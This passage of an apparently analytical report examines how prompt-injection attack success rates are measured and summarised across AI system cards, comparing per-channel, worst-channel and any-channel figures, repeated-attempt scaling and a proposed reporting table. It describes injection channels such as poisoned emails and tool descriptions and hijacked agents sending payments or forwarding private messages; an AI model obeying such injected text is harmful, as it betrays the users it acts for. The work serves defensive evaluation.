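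### Five mismatches between two published figures

A buyer might put OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5 next to Anthropic's 90.93% for Opus 5 and conclude that Opus 5 is far less safe. The two figures differ in almost every way that matters:

- The unit: OpenAI's is a score on which higher is better, while Anthropic's is the share of attempts that succeeded.
- The attacker: OpenAI used known attacks, and Anthropic used a tool that had trained on the test scenarios.
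- The number of attempts: Shade had 200 at each scenario, while a set of known attacks doesn't give the attacker a chance to keep revising.
- The safeguards: the figure for Opus 5 is without probes, which reduce it to 18.21%.
- The channel: one test covers connectors to outside services and the other covers coding.

Gray Swan's benchmark used the same attacks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. An attacker was about ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 5.

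Comparing one developer's system cards over time is nearly as difficult. Anthropic replaces tests when its models stop failing them, and it warned in May that the new coding results should not be compared with earlier ones. Stronger tests are better for finding weaknesses, but changing tests makes it harder to track robustness over time. Opus 4.6's 0% in coding and Opus 5's 90.93% come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model is worse.

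The prompt-injection sections of all four cards also lack a separate rate for poisoned tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues found some models far more vulnerable to these than to attacks through tool outputs.

### Criticism of the cards and the cost of disclosure

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous capabilities and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but wants the company to state in advance what biology result would change its conclusion.

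That criticism concerns catastrophic risks, but it also applies to prompt injection. None of the four earlier cards includes an attack success rate that would delay a release or require a safeguard in some setting. Without such a threshold, a reader can tell that 5.11% in computer use is worse than 0.61%, but not whether Anthropic considers it acceptable.

A stricter standard would be easier to apply to Anthropic than to a company that published less. Most of the problems described here are visible only because Anthropic reported several settings, gave results with and without safeguards, and included a stress test that its model failed in all 40 scenarios. A developer that tested one channel with old attacks could publish a single near-perfect figure and have no weak channel to explain.

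If customers and journalists compare only the worst number in each card, developers have a reason to run fewer and easier tests. Customers could reduce that incentive by treating an unreported channel as unknown instead of safe, and by asking every developer for results on the same outside benchmark, broken down by channel and measured with the safeguards the customer would have.

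## Per-channel, worst-case and averaged figures compared

A buyer choosing between two models may have attack success rates for five channels of each. Different ways of summarising these rates can favour different models.

### Four summaries of the same tests

Suppose researchers attack the same *n* scenarios through each of several channels. Let $y_{ic}$ be 1 if the attack succeeds in scenario *i* through channel *c*, and 0 if it fails. The ASR for a channel is

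$$a_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_{ic}.$$

A table by channel lists these rates. The other three summaries each reduce them to one number:

$$\text{weighted average}=\sum_c w_c\,a_c,\qquad \text{worst-channel rate}=\max_c a_c,\qquad \text{any-channel rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c y_{ic}.$$

The weights $w_c$ add up to 1. The any-channel rate is the fraction of scenarios in which the attack works through at least one channel.

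Suppose a poisoned email works in three of ten scenarios and a poisoned document works in two others. The equal-weight average is 25%, the worst-channel rate is 30% and the any-channel rate is 50%. If the document instead worked in two of the three scenarios where the email works, the any-channel rate would be 30%. The any-channel rate can't be calculated from the channel rates alone because it also depends on which scenarios each attack succeeds in.

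| Summary | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Table by channel | Where to add a defence, or which model suits an agent that uses only some channels |
| Weighted average | How many successful attacks to expect when the mix of attacks is known |
| Worst-channel rate | Whether a model meets a minimum standard when attackers can pick its weakest channel |
| Any-channel rate | Whether to trust an agent with something so valuable that one attacker would try every channel |

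The attacker also gets more attempts under the any-channel rate. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts would break 41% of scenarios, whether the attacker tried five channels once each or one channel five times. To show that using several channels helps the attacker, researchers should compare the any-channel rate with the success rate for the same number of attempts through the worst channel.

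The worst case also depends on when researchers take the maximum. In Sakib and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B's worst-channel rate is 45.4% if we average each channel over the four task suites and then take the worse channel, but 51.2% if we take the worse channel in each suite and then average. Taking the maximum in each scenario would give the any-channel rate, which is never lower than either figure.

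### GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash under each summary

GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, which had opposite weaknesses in that study, show how much the choice of summary matters.

| Summary | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 54.9% | 8.8% | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Tool description | 6.8% | 74.6% | GPT-4.1 |
| Average, equal weights | 30.9% | 41.7% | GPT-4.1 |
| Average, 90% weight on tool outputs | 50.1% | 15.4% | Gemini-3-Flash |
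| Worst-channel rate | 54.9% | 74.6% | GPT-4.1 |
| Any-channel rate | 54.9% to 61.7% | 74.6% to 83.4% | GPT-4.1 |

The any-channel rates are ranges because the published averages don't show in which scenarios attacks succeeded through both channels. Each rate is at least the higher of the two channel rates and at most their sum. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-4.1 is safer on this measure whatever the exact rates are.

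If *w* is the weight on tool outputs, the two averages are equal when

$$54.9w+6.8(1-w)=8.8w+74.6(1-w),$$

which gives *w* ≈ 0.595. Gemini-3-Flash looks safer once tool outputs carry more than about 60% of the weight.

The choice of summary figure can also decide which models pass a minimum standard. Suppose a company accepts only models with an ASR below 20%. On tool outputs alone, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Ministral-3B would pass. On the equal-weight average, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3B would pass. Only Ministral-3B would pass on the worst-channel rate. Across all 13 models, Sakib and colleagues found that ranking by the worst channel instead of by tool outputs reversed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs of models.

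### Why ordinary traffic gives the wrong weights

A company might weight each channel by how much outside text its agent reads through it. An office assistant may read hundreds of emails, which arrive as tool outputs, for every new tool description, so tool outputs could get 95% of the weight. GPT-4.1 would then average 52.5% and Gemini-3-Flash 12.1%.

These weights describe what the agent reads, but attackers don't spread their payloads in the same proportions. Someone who knew that Gemini-3-Flash was weak on tool descriptions would put every payload there and succeed 74.6% of the time. An attacker free to choose the weights would put them all on the weakest channel:

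$$\max_{w}\sum_c w_c\,a_c=\max_c a_c.$$

The worst-channel rate is therefore the weighted average that such an attacker would produce.

Weights based on records of past attacks are better than weights based on ordinary traffic, but attackers may change channels when a defence starts working. Even in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the overall rates partly reflect how contestants divided their attempts. They warn against treating such rates as measures of security in real use.

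Many attackers have no choice of channel, however. Anyone can email an office assistant, but few people can supply it with a tool. Suppose a share *q* of attackers can use either channel, the rest can reach only tool outputs, and everyone uses the best channel available. Attacks on GPT-4.1 would succeed 54.9% of the time whatever *q* was. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rate would be

$$8.8(1-q)+74.6q=8.8+65.8q.$$

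Gemini-3-Flash would be the safer choice unless more than 70% of attackers could supply a tool. On these figures, a company that writes all its own tool descriptions and protects them from tampering would be better off with Gemini-3-Flash, even though its worst-channel rate is higher. Weights based on who can write to each channel are more useful for this choice than weights based on traffic.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

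Researchers testing image classifiers against several kinds of altered picture faced the same choice of summary. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared the average error rate over all kinds of alteration with the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst kind for each picture. They considered the average "not the most appropriate from a security perspective". Their worst case corresponds to the any-channel rate, since the attacker can choose differently for every picture.

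One classifier, trained to resist slight changes to every pixel, misclassified 29.0% of small photographs altered in that way, but about 81% when the attacker concentrated the changes on fewer pixels. The two error rates averaged 55.1%. When the attacker could choose the kind of change for each photograph, the error was 83.6%, slightly higher than for concentrated changes alone.

If all channels failed in the same scenarios, the worst-channel and any-channel rates would be close, and testers could use the simpler one. The rates also seem likely to be close for a model with one very weak channel, but less so when two channels are about equally risky and fail in different scenarios.

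An attacker who combines methods can exceed even the any-channel rate. Tramèr and Boneh trained another classifier to resist both slight pixel changes and small rotations. Its error was 34.3% when the attacker could choose either kind of change and 44.0% when the attacker could mix them. But in the tests of DeepSeek Harness, attacks that used more than one channel did worse than a plain instruction.

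In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that measures worst-case accuracy across four attacks with fixed settings. A classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks works. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 published classifiers, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

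Using several attacks mattered because each failed in some cases where another succeeded. On some classifiers, accuracy under one of the four attacks was as much as 89 percentage points higher than under the most effective one. Attacks that produced similar average accuracy could also succeed on different pictures. On one classifier, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.2% and the four together reduced it to 29.4%, compared with the 58.6% its developers had reported.

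### Objections to the worst-channel rate

The worst-channel rate covers only the tested channels. A model with a low rate through emails and tool descriptions might be very vulnerable to attacks through images. An average has the same limitation, but a worst-case figure is more misleading because "worst case" sounds like a guarantee. A more accurate label would be "at least 20%, the worst of three channels tested".

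A greater problem is that developers can get a better figure by testing fewer channels, because adding a channel can raise the maximum but never lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched attack success rates to comparing patients' two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Comparing a maximum over two channels with a maximum over five is the same kind of mistake.

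Averages instead reward developers for including channels on which attacks fail. If GPT-4.1's developer added a third channel on which every attack failed, the model's equal-weight average would fall from 30.9% to 20.6%, although the model would be no safer. Both measures could be improved by following the example of AutoAttack, which gives everyone the same list of tests. Developers could report on a standard list of channels and mark any they skipped as "not tested". Until such a list exists, buyers should compare models only on channels that both developers tested.

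The maximum also leaves out every other channel. GPT-4o's worst-channel rate was 53.3%, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's 54.9%, but GPT-4o was about 20 points more vulnerable through tool descriptions. And if testers put more effort into one channel, that channel may look worst only because its attacks were better. Both are reasons to publish the worst-channel rate alongside the full table and a description of the attacks.

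How much harm an attack does can matter more than how often it succeeds. The five attacker goals in CAISI's hijacking tests ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, so their average attack success rate was a poor guide to the risk. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and dangerous, while mass data theft succeeded less often but would still do serious damage.

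A company can account for harm and access by estimating the expected loss from one attempt through each channel:

$$L_c=r_c\sum_g h_g\,a_{cg},$$

where $a_{cg}$ is the ASR for goal *g* through channel *c*, $h_g$ is the cost if the attacker reaches that goal, and $r_c$ is 1 if an outsider can write to the channel and 0 otherwise. The sum covers an attacker who pursues every goal. If the attacker can pursue only one, the company should take the largest term instead.

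Suppose an attack sent by email has a 40% chance of making an assistant hide a message, at a cost of $50, and an attack in a tool description has a 5% chance of making it send a $10,000 payment. The expected losses per attack are $20 and $500, so the channel with the lower ASR is the more serious problem. The costs are guesses and vary between companies, so developers should publish the ASR for each goal and let buyers supply the costs.

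### How noise inflates the maximum

Chance alone makes the worst-channel rate too high on average. Suppose a model's true ASR is 10% in every channel, and researchers run 45 trials in each. Some channels will show more than 10% by luck and others less, and the maximum always picks the unluckiest. For *C* channels that are equally risky and have independent errors, the expected maximum is roughly

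$$p+m_C\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *p* is the true rate, *n* is the number of trials per channel and $m_C$ is the average maximum of *C* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two channels and 1.16 for five. The expected worst-channel rate is therefore about 12.5% with two channels and 15% with five, although every true rate is 10%.

The example is realistic because most of Sakib and colleagues' models had only 45 trials per channel in the banking suite. The bias also adds to the penalty for testing more channels. With 450 trials per channel, the expected maximum would fall to about 10.8% for two channels and 11.6% for five.

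Researchers can avoid the upward bias by splitting the scenarios in half, using one half to identify the worst channel and the other to measure its rate. In the example, the second measurement would average 10%, however many channels they tested. But it would be less precise because it uses only half the data, and it could be too low if they identified the wrong channel from the first half.

The correction matters most when several channels have similar rates. It would make almost no difference for Gemini-3-Flash, whose two rates are 66 points apart.

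### What repeated attempts reveal about scenarios

The number of attempts can change a result as much as the choice of channel. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 78.6% of scenarios with 200 attempts at each. If attempts were independent, the success rate after *k* attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$, which reaches 78.6% after about eight. Anthropic published only the figures for one attempt and 200, so the rate may have stopped rising long before the 200th attempt.

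The table compares this and three other results with the formula's predictions. The Claude 4.5 and 4.6 results are for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, and CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | ASR per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 20.5% | 10 | 90% | 54.2% |
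| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| CAISI, five attacker goals | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The formula overestimates every result because some scenarios are easier to break than others. If scenario *i* has its own rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if all scenarios are equally easy to break. The more the scenarios vary in difficulty, the more of the successes are repeat breaks of the same easy ones.

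The computer-use percentages are consistent with 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded in 11 and failed in all 200 attempts in the other three. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, all 200 would fail in a given scenario about once in 10¹⁷ tests, so those three must have been far harder than the rest. The attempts weren't fully independent, because the attacker revised them as it went. Learning from earlier attempts should have led to more successes, but an attacker that kept trying similar ideas could have kept failing.

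Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation. They assume that the rates for different harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *k*, the share of requests broken is approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

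where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have success rates near zero, so extra attempts help slowly.

The two computer-use figures for Opus 4.6 fit a Beta distribution with α ≈ 0.29 and β ≈ 1.35. With these values, eight attempts would break about 47% of scenarios, and breaking 90% would take about 2,700 attempts. About three in ten scenarios would have less than a 1% chance of breaking on any one attempt. This is only an illustration, since two parameters can match two figures whether or not the distribution is right.

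Feng and colleagues tested the approach with more data. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text was less successful than a more sophisticated attack on a single attempt, but more successful within 15 attempts.

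Predictions far beyond the tested number of attempts are less reliable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average failure rate can fall slowly with more attempts, even though the chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially, because many problems have tiny success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that a log-normal distribution describes jailbreak success rates better than a Beta distribution. Under a log-normal distribution, fewer requests have success rates extremely close to zero, so fewer would still fail after a very persistent attacker's many attempts.

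Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect of this variation between requests by changing how randomly Llama 2 models chose their words. At most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness gave many requests that had almost never worked a small chance of success.

Researchers comparing channels should give the attacker the same number of attempts in each. A company assessing its own risk should use the number an attacker could realistically make in each. Someone can send an assistant 200 emails, but a supplier may get only one or two chances to poison a tool's description if the company reviews the tool before installing it.

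When attackers have enough attempts, whether any attack succeeds is no longer a useful way to compare models. CAISI noted that contestants in the public competition found at least one successful attack on every model. The models still differed in the share of scenarios broken. Contestants broke every scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about a third for Claude Opus 4.5.

### A reporting table

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured attack success rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, assumed attacker and sampling method as well as the model, so the same model can have different rates. In CAISI's tests of one model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

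Specialists can disagree about how many attempts were used to produce a published result. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggested that Tramèr and Boneh's classifiers might do worse against attacks that restart from new random points, saying that the pair had not mentioned using restarts. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for its attacks on small photographs. Reporting the number of attempts next to each result would prevent this kind of confusion.

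A report also needs the number of trials behind a zero. Kaur measures the evidence in a test with no successes by comparing how likely that outcome is under a higher true rate, $p_1$, and a lower one, $p_0$:

$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

If no attack succeeds in 45 trials, that is good evidence for a true success rate of 5% rather than 10%, because the result is only 0.09 times as likely at 10% as at 5%. It barely helps distinguish 0.5% from 1%, because it is 0.80 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%.

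The table below shows what a report on prompt injection might look like for an invented office assistant. The testers used the same 100 scenarios in every channel and made ten attempts at each. They had two days per channel to adapt their attacks, and they left the product's normal safeguards on. A program checked whether each attempt achieved the attacker's goal. Results for jailbreaks, which are a different kind of failure, would go in a separate table.

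| Channel | Who can write to it | Payloads that reached the model | ASR per attempt | Scenarios broken (95% interval) | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output (email) | Anyone | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2.1% | 9 of 100 (5% to 16%) | Forwarded a private message |
| Tool description | Suppliers of outside tools | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 24 of 100 (17% to 33%) | Sent a payment |
| Retrieved document | Staff and contractors | 120 of 1,000 | 0.0% | 0 of 100 (0% to 4%) | None |
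| Image | Anyone | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Worst channel tested | Suppliers of outside tools | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 24 of 100; 22 of 100 in a repeat on new scenarios | Sent a payment |
| Any of the three channels tested | Anyone listed for those channels | 2,120 of 3,000 | Not applicable | 28 of 100 (20% to 38%) | Sent a payment |

A buyer that uses no outside tools can ignore the tool-description row and look mainly at email. The figure for retrieved documents is zero mostly because the search software kept the payloads out, so it may not hold if the company changes its search settings. The table gives no weighted average because the right weights depend on who might attack each buyer and which channels those attackers can reach.
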